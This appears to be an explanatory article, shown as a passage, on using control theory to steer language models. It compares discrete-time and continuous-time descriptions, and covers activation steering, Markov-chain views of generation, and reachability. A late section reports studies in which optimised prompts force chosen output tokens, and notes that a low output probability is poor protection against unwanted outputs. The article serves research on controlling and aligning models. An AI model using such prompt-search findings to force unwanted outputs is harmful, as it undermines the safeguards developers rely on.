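# Control theory for aligning language models: discrete-time and continuous-time descriptions

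## Control theory and language models: the terms needed

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to move a system to a desired condition and keep it there. It developed around steam engines, power stations and aircraft, and its textbooks mostly describe such machines with differential equations, because speeds and temperatures change continuously. Large language models are computer programs that continue a text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers have used control theory to study what a prompt can make such a model write and how to keep its output within limits that a designer sets. Most of them treat the model as a system that advances in discrete steps, while a smaller group uses differential equations. The consequences of that choice depend on a few ideas from control theory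 and on what happens inside a language model.

### A heated room

The *state* of a system is the information that, together with future inputs and any noise, determines its future behaviour. For a heated room, a simple model might use only the air temperature as the state. Åström and Murray, in their textbook on feedback systems, describe the state as a summary of the past that serves to predict the future, and the modeller chooses how detailed to make that summary. A radiator that stays hot after the boiler stops will keep warming the room, so a more careful model would add the radiator's temperature to the state.

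The *control input* is the part of the system a designer can choose, which for the room is the heater's power. The *output* is the measured quantity, such as the reading of a thermometer by the door. A *disturbance* is an outside influence the designer did not choose, such as an open window or a cold front.

Suppose that the outdoor temperature is 10 °C, and that the room loses 0.2 degrees per hour for every degree by which it is warmer than the outdoors. If x is the room temperature and the heater adds u degrees per hour, then

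dx/dt = −0.2 (x − 10) + u

where dx/dt means the rate at which x changes. A heater that supplies u = 2 holds the room at 20 °C, since the losses are then also 2 degrees per hour.

Now suppose the outdoor temperature falls to 5 °C. Under *open-loop* control, the designer fixes the input in advance. If a timer keeps u at 2, for instance, the room cools and settles at 15 °C. Under *closed-loop* control, a rule computes the input from measurements of the current state. A simple rule is u = 2 + (20 − x), which adds one unit of heating for each degree of shortfall. The room then settles at about 19.2 °C, so the rule corrects most of the effect of the colder weather without measuring the outdoor temperature.

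Feedback also has drawbacks. Åström and Murray warn that it can cause oscillations or runaway behaviour, and that it feeds sensor errors into the system. Even a good household thermostat has to switch the heater off slightly early, because some of the heat has yet to arrive.

### Counted steps and continuous change

The equation for the room is a case of the general form dx/dt = f(x, u), which describes a *continuous-time system*. The function f gives the rate of change at every instant. A *discrete-time system* follows a difference equation instead:

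x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k))

Here k counts steps, and F gives the next state itself. So f returns a speed, and F returns a place.

An *Euler step* turns the first kind of equation into the second. Start with the room at 20 °C, the outdoors at 10 °C and the heater off. The room is cooling at 2 degrees per hour. Pretend that this rate holds for a full hour, and the estimate for the end of the hour is 18 °C. The true value is 18.19 °C, because cooling slows as the room gets closer to the outdoor temperature. Two half-hour steps do better: the first leads to 19 °C, where the rate is 1.8 degrees per hour, and the second to 18.1 °C. For a step of length h the recipe is

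x(k+1) = x(k) + h · f(x(k), u(k))

and halving h roughly halves the error at the end of the hour, although a step that is far too long can make the computed temperature swing out of control when the real one does not.

Some difference equations do not come from a differential equation in this way. The balance of a savings account that receives interest once a year follows a difference equation exactly, with no underlying continuous process for the yearly figures to approximate. Much of the disagreement over continuous-time methods can be framed as whether a language model is more like the room or the savings account.

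### Inside a language model

Most large language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, writes out a transformer's whole computation in the notation of control theory, using the dimensions of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Current models are much larger but have a similar design.

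The program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words such as "ing". GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The program then looks up an *embedding* for each token, a list of 768 numbers that the model learned during training, and adds to it a second list that encodes the token's position. The model then works with these lists, called vectors. It can handle at most 1,024 tokens at once, so the program cuts off the beginning of a longer text.

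The vectors then pass through 12 layers. A layer does not replace a token's vector. It computes an update and adds it:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + g(x(ℓ), ℓ)

where ℓ counts layers and g stands for the layer's computation. The running sum is the *residual stream*, and its value for one token at one layer is an *activation*. The equation has the form of an Euler step with h = 1, as Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out. The resemblance alone does not settle whether the layers of a trained model trace out anything smooth.

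Each layer updates the vectors in two parts. The first is *attention*, which moves information between tokens. For every token, the layer computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Later tokens get a weight of zero, so adding a word to the end of a text doesn't change the vectors of earlier words. GPT-2 small does this 12 times in parallel in each layer, with different learned weights. The second part is a small network that processes each token separately. In GPT-2 small, it expands the token's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and reduces the result back to 768.

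Before each part, the layer normalises a copy of the vector by shifting its numbers to an average of zero and rescaling them to a standard spread. Pakniyat shows that this projects the vector onto a sphere. The layer's update therefore depends on the activation's direction and hardly at all on its length, which matters for methods that modify activations.

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of token i is

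p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(i) is its logit, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that the user or developer picks. Take a vocabulary of just three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 the favourite rises to 87%, and at T = 2 it falls to 51%. As T approaches zero the program always takes the top token, a practice known as greedy decoding. Otherwise it draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and goes through the layers again for the next one.

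In plain generation, the model's output returns as its input, but nothing compares the text with a target and corrects it. The cycle is therefore not closed-loop control, although it looks like a closed loop. Pakniyat calls it an uncontrolled recursion, which seems the right name.

### Where a designer can intervene

*Toward a Control Theory of LLMs*, a blog post by one of the researchers behind a 2023 paper on prompting, applies control engineering terms directly to language models. The language model is the "plant", the system being controlled. The tokens that the designer supplies are the control input, and unpredictable text from users is a disturbance. In a customer-service chatbot, for example, the company's opening instructions are control input, and whatever users type is a disturbance.

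*Prompting* changes only the tokens. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights, the learned numbers inside every layer. In control terms, it replaces the map F with a new map that stays in place for every later conversation. In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) discuss a closely related method, model editing, which aims to change one behaviour, such as the answer to a factual question, without changing unrelated answers. They list unintended side effects among its risks.

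*Activation steering* changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. In its simplest version, activation addition, the program adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

x(ℓ) ← x(ℓ) + αv

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart, Leech and colleagues, 2023) finds a vector by running the model on two contrasting prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, and subtracting the second activation from the first. The difference should point roughly from hate towards love. The method computes it once, before the model starts on the user's text. Other researchers average over many prompts. *Steering Awareness* (2025) takes the activation for the prompt "Tell me about" plus a concept, subtracts the average activation for 152 neutral words, and adds the result about two-thirds of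 the way through the layers, at the last token of the prompt. It keeps each vector at its original length, so a strength of 4 can change the activation more for one concept than for another.

The same vector can have different effects. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes this to the activation it is added to and the computation in the remaining layers. Normalisation illustrates why the activation matters, because it leaves the next layer using almost nothing but the activation's direction. A vector of length 5, added at a right angle to an activation of length 10, turns that activation by about 27 degrees, but it would turn an activation of length 100 by only about 3 degrees.

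Nosrati and colleagues classify prompting as open-loop control and activation steering as state feedback. The first label fits a prompt written in advance. The second doesn't fit activation addition, because the designer fixes v and α before the run and the program adds αv whatever the current activation is, just as the timer heats the room in any weather. A steering method is closed-loop only when it measures the activation and computes the correction from that measurement. Some methods do this, but simple activation addition doesn't share their advantages.

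### What "alignment" refers to

In AI safety, alignment usually means that a system pursues the aims its developers or users intend, including in untested situations. Studies that apply control methods to language models mostly work with scores for narrower properties: toxicity, truthfulness, helpfulness or refusal. To measure toxicity, researchers let the model write many continuations and rate them with a classifier, a second model that detects abusive text. For truthfulness, they often use a fixed set of questions such as TruthfulQA. People, or another model standing in for them, rate helpfulness. Refusal is the share of harmful requests that the model turns down, and careful studies also report how many harmless requests it turns down by mistake.

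Lowering a toxicity score can be well worthwhile, but it is weak evidence of alignment in the wider sense. Nosrati and colleagues add that benchmarks like TruthfulQA test isolated questions and answers, whereas real users hold long conversations in which each turn depends on the previous ones.

Error is harder to measure for text than for the heated room, where the target is a temperature and the distance between state and target is found by subtraction. Pakniyat observes that neither the distance between token sequences nor the distance between their embeddings measures, in general, how wrong an answer is. For example, "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" are nearly the same text, but the doses differ by a factor of ten. Measuring the error requires a separate function, an evaluator, that compares a finished claim with a reference. Half a sentence therefore has no error value, so a controller that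 corrects the model in mid-sentence needs a substitute signal, and its success depends on how well that signal tracks the actual error.

### Time and state are separate choices

*Toward a Control Theory of LLMs* lists "discrete state and time" as a single difference between language models and the systems of classical control, and Nosrati and colleagues also pair the two. This is accurate for the text itself, but discrete time and discrete state are separate properties, and all four combinations of discrete and continuous occur.

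| | Discrete state | Continuous state |
|---|---|---|
| **Discrete time** | The text so far, which grows by one token per step | Activations that pass from one layer to the next; the room temperature by Euler steps |
| **Continuous time** | The number of people in a shop, which jumps by whole persons at any moment | The room temperature under dx/dt = f(x, u) |

The top right corner is the one that people tend to overlook. Inside the model the state consists of vectors of real numbers, yet it changes only 12 times on the way through GPT-2 small. (A computer stores those numbers with limited precision, so strictly speaking they are discrete as well, but the gaps are small enough to ignore for most purposes.)

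Much of the convenience of working with activations comes from the state being continuous and doesn't depend on time being continuous. An activation can change by any small amount in any direction, and the derivative of the logits with respect to the state gives the effect of a small change. Tokens are discrete, so a designer looking for the best ten-token prompt in GPT-2's vocabulary faces about 10^47 candidates, with no guarantee that similar prompts have similar effects. A continuous-time description makes the further assumption that the state has a derivative with respect to time. A method can use the derivative with respect to the state without making that assumption.

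## What counts as time in a language model, and why most work counts it in steps

Time in a language model can mean the order of layers in a forward pass (one run of the text through the whole network), of tokens in a text, of turns in a conversation, or of steps in training. A steering method can add another variable that serves as time. Terms like "speed", "delay" and "steady state" mean something different for each of these, so whether time is discrete depends first on the choice of time variable.

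### Five candidates

| Kind of time | State | One step | Length | Randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer time | The activations of all tokens in the text | A layer adds its update: x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + g(x(ℓ), ℓ) | 12 steps in GPT-2 small; 6 to about 100 across models | None, for a given text and given weights |
| Token time | The text so far | The program picks the next token and appends it | Until an end marker or a length limit | The draw of each token |
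| Turns and tool calls | The text, plus anything relevant outside it | A user's message or a tool's result joins the text | Unknown in advance | Users, tools, and the draws within each turn |
| Training time | The weights | The training program shifts the weights a little to reduce the prediction error | The developer decides | The random choice of training examples |
| Steering time | One activation | The method moves the activation a short way along a direction v(a) | From 0 to the steering strength α | Usually none |

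Farid describes layers, training steps and generated tokens as three clocks, and shows how they nest. The model runs through all its layers to generate each token. A training step also runs through all the layers, using text from the training data, and then changes the weights that every later forward pass uses. The clocks differ greatly in speed. Generation leaves the weights unchanged, and a single training step shifts them only in proportion to the learning rate, a small number set by the developer. Researchers who study prompting or steering can therefore treat the weights as constant, and training time mostly drops out of their equations.

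Whether training is classified as closed-loop or open-loop can depend on what counts as time. Farid calls training a closed loop because the training program measures the model's error and corrects the weights. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, call it an open-loop design problem. They treat the layers as time and the weights as the control input, which is open-loop because the weights in layer 7, for example, are the same whatever activation arrives there. Both descriptions are right, since feedback over training time produces a fixed schedule of weights for layer time. Similarly, a caretaker might reset a heater's timer every evening after reading the day's temperatures.

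Turns are a much coarser unit. *Drift No More?* (2025) models a conversation with a single number per turn, D, which measures how far a model's behaviour has diverged from that of a reference model:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t), t) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is a systematic change, η a random disturbance of limited size, and δ the effect of a corrective message such as a reminder. Hundreds of tokens may pass between one value of D and the next. A one-number model is easy to analyse, but D only summarises the conversation's full state, so two conversations with the same D can continue quite differently.

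Unlike the other kinds of time, steering time corresponds to nothing in the model. The survey *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) describes activation addition, which replaces an activation a with a + αv(a), as one Euler step of length α for the equation da/dt = v(a). As t runs from 0 to α, the text doesn't grow and the activation stays at the same layer. A designer can divide this interval into one step or many.

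### Across the layers and along the text

Layer time and token time are easy to confuse because activations change along both. For a five-token text in GPT-2 small, the activations form a grid with one column for each token, a bottom row for the embeddings, and twelve rows above it for the layer outputs. *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls a path up one column vertical and a path along one row horizontal. A vertical path uses different weights at each step, while a horizontal path reuses the same network, with a randomly drawn token between one column and the next.

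A horizontal path also shows only part of the state. The newest token's activation at layer 6 doesn't determine the one in the next column, which also depends on the earlier columns and on the token the program draws. *Chaos in reason* therefore defines its system on the entire context window (all the tokens the model can take into account at once) and tracks the newest activation as a kind of measurement.

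Pakniyat says control papers "routinely conflate" the two kinds of time. The computation over layers is deterministic and short, and its state is a table of real numbers, whereas text generation is random and open-ended, with a string of symbols as its state. Pakniyat cites no examples, and several papers from 2026, including those by Farid and by Rodríguez Abella and colleagues, distinguish the two.

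The confusion would matter where it occurs, though, because a guarantee across the layers does not carry over to the generated text. Suppose someone proves that a small disturbance to an activation stays small through all twelve layers and changes no logit by more than 0.02. If the two leading tokens have logits of 2.00 and 1.99, that disturbance can still swap them. Under greedy decoding the model then produces a different token, and the rest of the text may be completely different.

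One passage in *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* does seem open to Pakniyat's objection. It notes that most control work treats language models as discrete systems, and argues that researchers should interpret this work through continuous systems, since discrete systems often arise as numerical approximations of continuous ones. The surrounding discussion covers prompting, which acts in token time, and activation addition, which the survey describes in steering time, but the argument doesn't distinguish between the two. This causes no problem for steering time, because a designer can define that variable as continuous. Applying the argument to token time would require a continuous process that the tokens approximate, and the survey doesn't identify one.

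### When the model calls a tool

Many current systems let a language model call other programs, which adds a clock that ticks at irregular intervals. Pakniyat describes such a system as *hybrid*, control engineers' term for systems that switch between distinct modes, each with its own rule of change. A room with a thermostat is hybrid because its temperature follows one equation when the heater is on and another when it is off.

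Pakniyat's version has two modes. In the first, the model generates text token by token. When it produces a token that signals a tool call, the system switches to the second mode, in which generation stops and the tool runs. The program then appends the tool's result to the text, cuts off the beginning if the text has become too long, and returns to the first mode. For example, if the model calls a calculator to multiply 17 by 23, the calculator returns 391, and the model continues from text that includes this number. In control terms, this change to the text is a *state jump*, in which several tokens that the model did not generate enter the state at once.

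Time in a language model can be counted in layers, tokens or tool calls, which proceed at different rates. The hardware determines how fast the model computes each layer, tokens arrive at nearly regular intervals, and tool calls occur at times not known in advance because they depend on the text.

Tool calls also introduce physical time. Whether a calculator takes a millisecond or a minute makes no difference to the text. But a robot arm moves in real time, following laws that engineers write as differential equations, and it may keep moving while the model computes its next instruction. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats reasoning and tool use as sources of delay in a feedback loop, a well-known cause of oscillation, and treats a change of strategy as switching.

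The text may also stop being a complete state when the model uses tools. If a tool has changed a file, what happens next depends on the file's contents, whether or not they appear in the text. Pakniyat's framework can include such outside variables, but Pakniyat leaves the detailed analysis of the hybrid system to future work. The paper's results concern layers and plain generation.

### Two formal definitions of token time

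The most explicit definition of a language model as a system in token time comes from Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, the paper behind the blog post *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs*. It has four main parts:

- The time set is the natural numbers.
- The state space is the set of all token sequences of any length.
- The input at each step is either one token from the vocabulary or nothing, written ∅.
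- The transition rule appends the input token if there is one. Otherwise it appends a token drawn from the model's probabilities.

In symbols, with + for joining sequences,

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) if u(t) ≠ ∅, and x(t) + x′ otherwise,

where x′ is the token that the program draws. An output function then reads off the last r tokens. Take the state "The sky is". If the controller supplies nothing, the model will probably add "blue". If the controller supplies "not", the state becomes "The sky is not", and the model can continue from there.

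Bhargava and colleagues start from a general definition of a system, in which the time set can be the natural numbers (discrete time) or the positive real numbers (continuous time). They choose discrete time only when they apply the definition to language models.

The definition assumes that the controller decides at every step whether to write or to let the model write. This is true for people who build a system around a model, but may not be for users of a commercial service that returns only finished answers. The definition also permits trivial control, where the controller types the desired answer itself. Bhargava and colleagues exclude that case when they ask which outputs a prompt can produce.

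Pakniyat raises two objections. The first is that the transition rule puts control tokens at the end of the text, but when Bhargava and colleagues study prompts, they put them in front of a given text, which amounts to changing the initial state. Bhargava and colleagues regard the order as largely a design decision. Pakniyat has a point about the notation, but it looks simple to fix by starting from an empty text, entering the prompt as control input, and then entering the given text as a disturbance.

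The other objection is that the definition treats the entire network as one fixed operation. The resulting system contains no activations, so it can't represent activation steering. A designer who wants to intervene at layer 8 needs a state that includes that layer's activations.

Programs that run language models usually store the keys and values that attention has computed for earlier tokens, so that they needn't compute them again. Pakniyat proves that this *key-value cache* is an exact state in the control sense. The proof relies on the fact that new tokens don't change the vectors of earlier ones, so the old keys and values stay valid. Together with the next token, they determine the next probabilities and the next cache. In GPT-2 small, the cache grows by 18,432 numbers per token, from 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and 128 numbers per head. The result holds as long as the text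 fits in the context window. Once the program drops the first token, the remaining entries still depend on it and no longer match those from a fresh run on the shortened text.

A state of real numbers that advances in token time also appears in an earlier paper. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, note that one can describe generation either after the draw, when the state consists of tokens, or before it, when the model has computed a vector with one logit for each token in the vocabulary. They choose the vector, because it can vary continuously, and write

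x(t+1) = f(x(1), …, x(t)) + n(t)

where n(t) is a noise term that stands for the random draw. They also give the model a fixed memory of C positions. At each step every entry moves along by one place, the oldest drops out, and the new one enters at the end.

The size of the noise term in a language model depends on the state. When the model gives one token a probability of 99.9%, the random draw hardly ever makes a difference, but when two tokens have 50% each, the draw determines how the text continues. In the heated room, noise might instead be a small random error in the thermometer that has nothing to do with the temperature. Many textbook results assume that noise is independent of the state, so they don't automatically carry over to language models.

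For conversations, Soatto and colleagues use another time index, k = 2t, which advances once both the model and the user have contributed. Each side adds one entry per turn, whereas a real message has many tokens. The definition by Bhargava and colleagues is more flexible because the controller can add nothing for as many steps as the model needs.

So the two papers describe the state differently, but both count time in steps. Later work shows the same pattern. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) uses discrete time and discrete states. *How to Tame Your LLM* (2025) introduces "continuous state machines", in which the state space is continuous but each chosen token still advances the state by one discrete step.

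### Which reasons are really about time

Arguments for treating a language model as a discrete-time system usually rest on some mix of five observations, which are all broadly accurate, but most of them are not reasons for discrete time. The observations are that text comes in tokens, the state grows with each token, each position in the text holds either an input token or a generated one, sampling makes the state jump, and the layers are few and have separate weights. Bhargava and colleagues list the first three as differences from systems that follow differential equations.

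Token time is discrete because the transition rule runs once per token, and nothing that happens between runs affects the result. If a computer pauses for an hour in the middle of a sentence and then resumes, the probabilities for the next token are the same as they would have been without the pause. The fact that text comes in tokens makes the state discrete, but this alone does not make time discrete. The number of people in a shop is also a discrete state, yet it changes in continuous time, so an hour's wait changes how many people one should expect to find there. In this respect, plain text generation is like the savings account rather than the heated room.

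This could change if the time between tokens carried information, as pauses do in speech. Some researchers assign continuous durations to tokens, but they have to add them to the model because an ordinary language model receives only the order of the tokens.

The growing state has little to do with whether time is discrete or continuous, because differential equations and difference equations both normally have a state of fixed size. Growth also depends on how the model is described. Soatto and colleagues pad short texts with blank tokens up to the length of the window, so their state has a constant size from the start. Some language models don't have a growing state. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) examines models such as Mamba, which compress everything they have read into a vector of fixed length. Their design starts from a linear differential equation,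 which the developers convert into a step-by-step rule. These models still read one token at a time, so they work in steps even though their state doesn't grow.

The rule that each position holds either an input or a generated token is also a poor reason to class language models as discrete-time, because it sets them apart from ordinary discrete-time systems. Bhargava and colleagues contrast it with traditional discrete stochastic systems, in which the control input and the system's own dynamics act on the state together. The rule is a reason to use the theory of switched systems, which exists for both discrete and continuous time. It also applies only to tokens. In activation steering, the added vector and the layer's own update both go into the same activation.

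Sampling is a more serious obstacle to differential equations, because the solution of an ordinary differential equation cannot jump. If the program draws "not" where it might have drawn "blue", the state lands in a different place with nothing in between. This rules out ordinary differential equations but not continuous time, since mathematicians have a well-developed theory of processes that jump at arbitrary moments. The jumps would occur even without randomness, because at a temperature of zero there is no random draw but the text still changes by a whole token at each step.

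Farid mentions a variant in which the program doesn't draw a token but feeds back the average embedding of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The state is now continuous, the randomness is gone, and a small change in the input leads to a small change after one step. This is still a discrete-time system because the program applies a map again and again, so the jumps can be removed without removing the steps.

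The last observation applies only to layer time. Along the text, the weights are the same at every step, and there can be thousands of steps. Within the forward pass, the observation does matter, though perhaps less than it first appears. Separate weights in each layer make the system *non-autonomous*, which means that its rule changes over time, but differential equations can have changing rules too. In the room example, dx/dt would depend on the hour as well as the temperature. A continuous description needs the rule to change gradually, and this isn't guaranteed when layers are trained separately.

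Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe what can be proved for residual networks, the broader family that includes transformers, in which each layer adds an update to its input. Given a differential equation with known, bounded weights that vary with time, a residual network can, under suitable conditions, follow the equation as closely as one likes if it has enough layers and each update is small enough. It is harder to show the reverse, that weights learned in training approach a continuous schedule as the network gets deeper. Known results either assume that the ideal schedule varies smoothly or change the training objective to penalise large differences between the weights of neighbouring layers. Developers of ordinary language models usually do neither, and GPT-2 small has a fixed depth of 12 layers, which limits how closely it can approximate a differential equation.

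Farid points out that the small number of layers creates another problem. Concepts such as an attractor, a set of states that a system approaches in the long run, have no direct meaning for a process that ends after 12 or even 100 steps. Researchers have to replace them with finite-time versions. But a differential equation that runs over a short interval has the same problem, so this is more an objection to long-run theorems than to continuous time.

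The discrete description is exact for token time because nothing between the steps matters. It is also exact for layer time, since each layer is one step of computation, but a continuous description of layer time might be a good approximation. Testing this requires measurements on trained models. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues observe that continuous-time control theory is substantially more developed than its discrete-time counterpart, and that its results are often more intuitive. This is a fair practical reason to try a continuous description, provided that somebody checks the error, but it is not evidence about how a language model works.

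### What follows from a finite number of texts

In the discrete description, a model with a limited context window and a finite vocabulary can only be in finitely many states. If the next state depends only on the current one and a random draw, the model is a *finite Markov chain*, one of the best-understood objects in probability theory. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) derives this representation for any model that generates text token by token, whatever its internal design, and Pakniyat derives the same one.

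Their smallest example has a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. There are 2 texts of length one, 4 of length two and 8 of length three, which makes 14 states. From "01" the chain can go to "010" or "011". The window is full at "011", so the program drops the first digit and the chain goes to "110" or "111". The six shorter texts are *transient* because the chain leaves them and never comes back. It then moves forever among the eight full windows, which are *recurrent*.

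The formula for the probabilities never gives exactly zero, so the model always has some chance of producing any three digits in order. Any full window can therefore follow any other after three steps. This guarantees a single *stationary distribution*, a set of long-run probabilities for the states. The chain approaches this distribution from every starting point, so the prompt makes no difference in the very long run.

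Zekri and colleagues trained a small model on a sequence of 40 digits, in which every three digits determine the next, and extracted all its transition probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the resulting Markov chain reached its stationary distribution after about 300 steps. At a temperature of 2 it took only 30 steps, and at 0.2 it had not reached the distribution after a million. A low temperature makes some transitions so rare that the chain hardly explores its state space.

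They also prove a general bound. For a window of K tokens, the chance of being in any given state after n steps differs from its long-run value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(n/K − 1)

with n/K rounded down, where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. For the toy model this is informative. For a real one it is not. GPT-2 small has about 10^4814 possible full windows. The probabilities of reaching them add up to one, so the smallest can be at most 1 in 10^4814, and the bound stays close to 1 for any text that anyone will ever generate. Convergence could be faster than the bound requires, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. Zekri and colleagues suggest that the stationary distribution is a proxy for the model's understanding of language, which is hard to assess for a quantity that nobody can compute or observe at that scale.

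Uniqueness also depends on the decoding rule. Many programs draw only from the k most probable tokens. Some windows may then be unreachable from others, so the argument for a single stationary distribution fails. Pakniyat claims only that at least one exists, which is true for every finite chain.

Greedy decoding is the extreme case. It has no randomness, so each state has exactly one successor, and Pakniyat shows that the text must end in a cycle. The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. A path through a finite set of states must eventually return to one it has already visited, and from there it repeats the same steps forever.

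In the toy example, suppose the next digit is 0 if the last three digits have an even sum and 1 if they have an odd sum. Starting from 011, the chain moves through 110, 100 and 001 before returning to 011, which produces the repeating text 011001100110. The window 101 alternates with 010, while 000 and 111 each lead back to themselves. The eight full windows therefore form four separate cycles, and because the rule has no randomness, the starting text permanently determines which cycle the chain follows.

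The proof depends on the finite number of states as much as on the discrete steps. A difference equation for a real-valued quantity can run indefinitely without repeating a value. For example, savings that earn interest each year never return to an earlier balance if the owner makes no withdrawals and the bank doesn't round.

Pakniyat concludes that the repetitive loops in greedy decoding follow directly from this theorem. That seems too strong. The theorem guarantees a cycle only within as many steps as there are states, which for GPT-2 small is again about 10^4814. And a text that hasn't yet filled the window gets longer with every token, so it cannot return to an earlier state. GPT-2 small's window holds 1,024 tokens, so if the model starts repeating a sentence after a hundred tokens, it is not in a cycle in the theorem's sense. Farid treats the whole growing text as the state and rightly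 concludes that a statement about such a loop concerns the most recent tokens, and that explaining the loop requires explaining why the model assigns a high probability to what it has just written.

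## Reachability and controllability: what a prompt or other input can make a model do

Under greedy decoding, the starting text determines all the text that follows, and a designer who writes a prompt chooses part of that starting text. The effect of this choice is limited by the *reachable set*, which contains all states or outputs that some allowed input can produce from a given start. Suppose the heater in the room can supply between 0 and 3 degrees per hour while the outdoor temperature is 10 °C. Starting from 20 °C, a designer can bring the room to any temperature above 10 °C and below 25 °C. The heater is too weak to bring it to 30 °C under any control rule.

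A system is *controllable* if every target is reachable from every start. The room is controllable only over the range from 15 to 22 °C, which is all its occupants need. For language models, too, usually only a limited set of targets matters in practice.

### Prompts that produce a chosen token

Bhargava and colleagues fix a text x₀, put a prompt of at most k tokens in front of it, and have the model continue by greedy decoding. The reachable set Rᵏ(x₀) contains every output that some such prompt produces. Full controllability would require this set to contain every possible sequence of tokens, which is impossible for any model when prompt length is limited, because each prompt yields only one output. For example, GPT-2 has about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, far too few to produce all of the roughly 10^94 possible twenty-token outputs.

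They therefore propose a statistical measure. Given a data set of starting texts and targets, a model is *k-ε controllable* if at most a fraction ε of the targets y are out of reach for prompts of at most k tokens:

Pr[ y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀) ] ≤ ε

Here is a made-up data set of five pairs:

| Starting text | Target token | Shortest prompt that works |
|---|---|---|
| The sky is | blue | No prompt needed |
| The sky is | green | 2 tokens |
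| Two plus two is | four | No prompt needed |
| Two plus two is | five | 3 tokens |
| The cat sat on the | although | None of up to 10 tokens |

For k = 2, three of the five targets are reachable, so ε is 0.4. For k = 3, ε falls to 0.2, and it stays there up to k = 10. Under the definition, each pair may have its own prompt, and that prompt may contain the target word.

The experiment from 2023 used three models of the time, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, whose names give their approximate number of weights in billions. The starting texts were passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and each target was a single token. A search program tried out prompts of up to ten tokens and kept those that made the target more probable. It succeeded in these shares of cases:

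| Target | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that actually comes next in Wikitext | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model considers most likely | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

The 97% figure is the best known, but it concerns an easy target, since a model trained to predict text often already gives the correct token a high probability. The 75 most likely tokens make up only about 0.1% of Falcon's vocabulary, and that test used just 25 starting texts (10 for Falcon-40b). The last row is the most informative about the whole vocabulary. Even there, prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely, and a token's initial rank was a poor predictor of how long a prompt it needed. A low initial probability is therefore poor protection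 against an unwanted output.

All these figures are lower bounds on the reachable set. Finding a prompt that works proves that the target is reachable, but a failed search doesn't prove it unreachable, because the program can try only a tiny share of the candidates. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt of limited length exists is *NP-complete*, even for a single question and answer. Checking a proposed prompt is quick, but no algorithm can settle the question quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For the proof, they construct a transformer for which finding a prompt amounts to solving a logic puzzle. Trained models may well be easier to search than this worst case.

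### Ordinary requests to newer models

Most designers ask a model for what they want rather than search for strange strings of tokens. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such requests control the output. In its main experiment, a program asks the model for a story with a given formality on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate model scores the story, and the program reports the score and asks again, for up to five turns.

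They count an output as controllable if it is reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of the starting texts. Their small example uses four starting texts (an empty text, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey") and requests for sentences of length one to ten. If only the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are reachable from three of the four starting texts, those lengths form the controllable set for α = 0.25.

The method treats the model as a closed box and relies on sampling. If there are N possible outcomes, then m random requests will, with confidence 1 − δ, turn up every outcome that has a probability of at least p, provided that m is at least N and

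m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

For ten outcomes, p = 5% and 95% confidence, 104 requests are enough. The guarantee covers only the kind of request the experimenter samples. An odd prompt that nobody thought to sample could still reach an outcome the method classes as unreachable.

Without examples in the request, none of three models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) covered the whole formality scale from 90% of the starting points. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did so by the fifth turn, though they often overshot the target on the way, even with feedback that stated the requested and achieved scores. Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the larger ones covered more of the scale, but the largest still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, not much better than the 0.33 expected from random scores. Other tasks were far easier, and Gemma3-4B was almost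 perfect at producing text of a requested length.

These models are small by current standards, and the trend suggests that larger ones would do better. The results don't contradict the earlier experiment, because a model can be highly controllable by prompts that a search program finds and still respond poorly to plain requests.

### An upper bound for one attention layer

Showing that an output is unreachable requires a proof, and Bhargava and colleagues give one for a single attention layer. Attention weights add up to one, so the prompt can influence a token of the given text only by drawing attention away from the rest of that text. The layer's matrices limit how much attention the prompt can draw.

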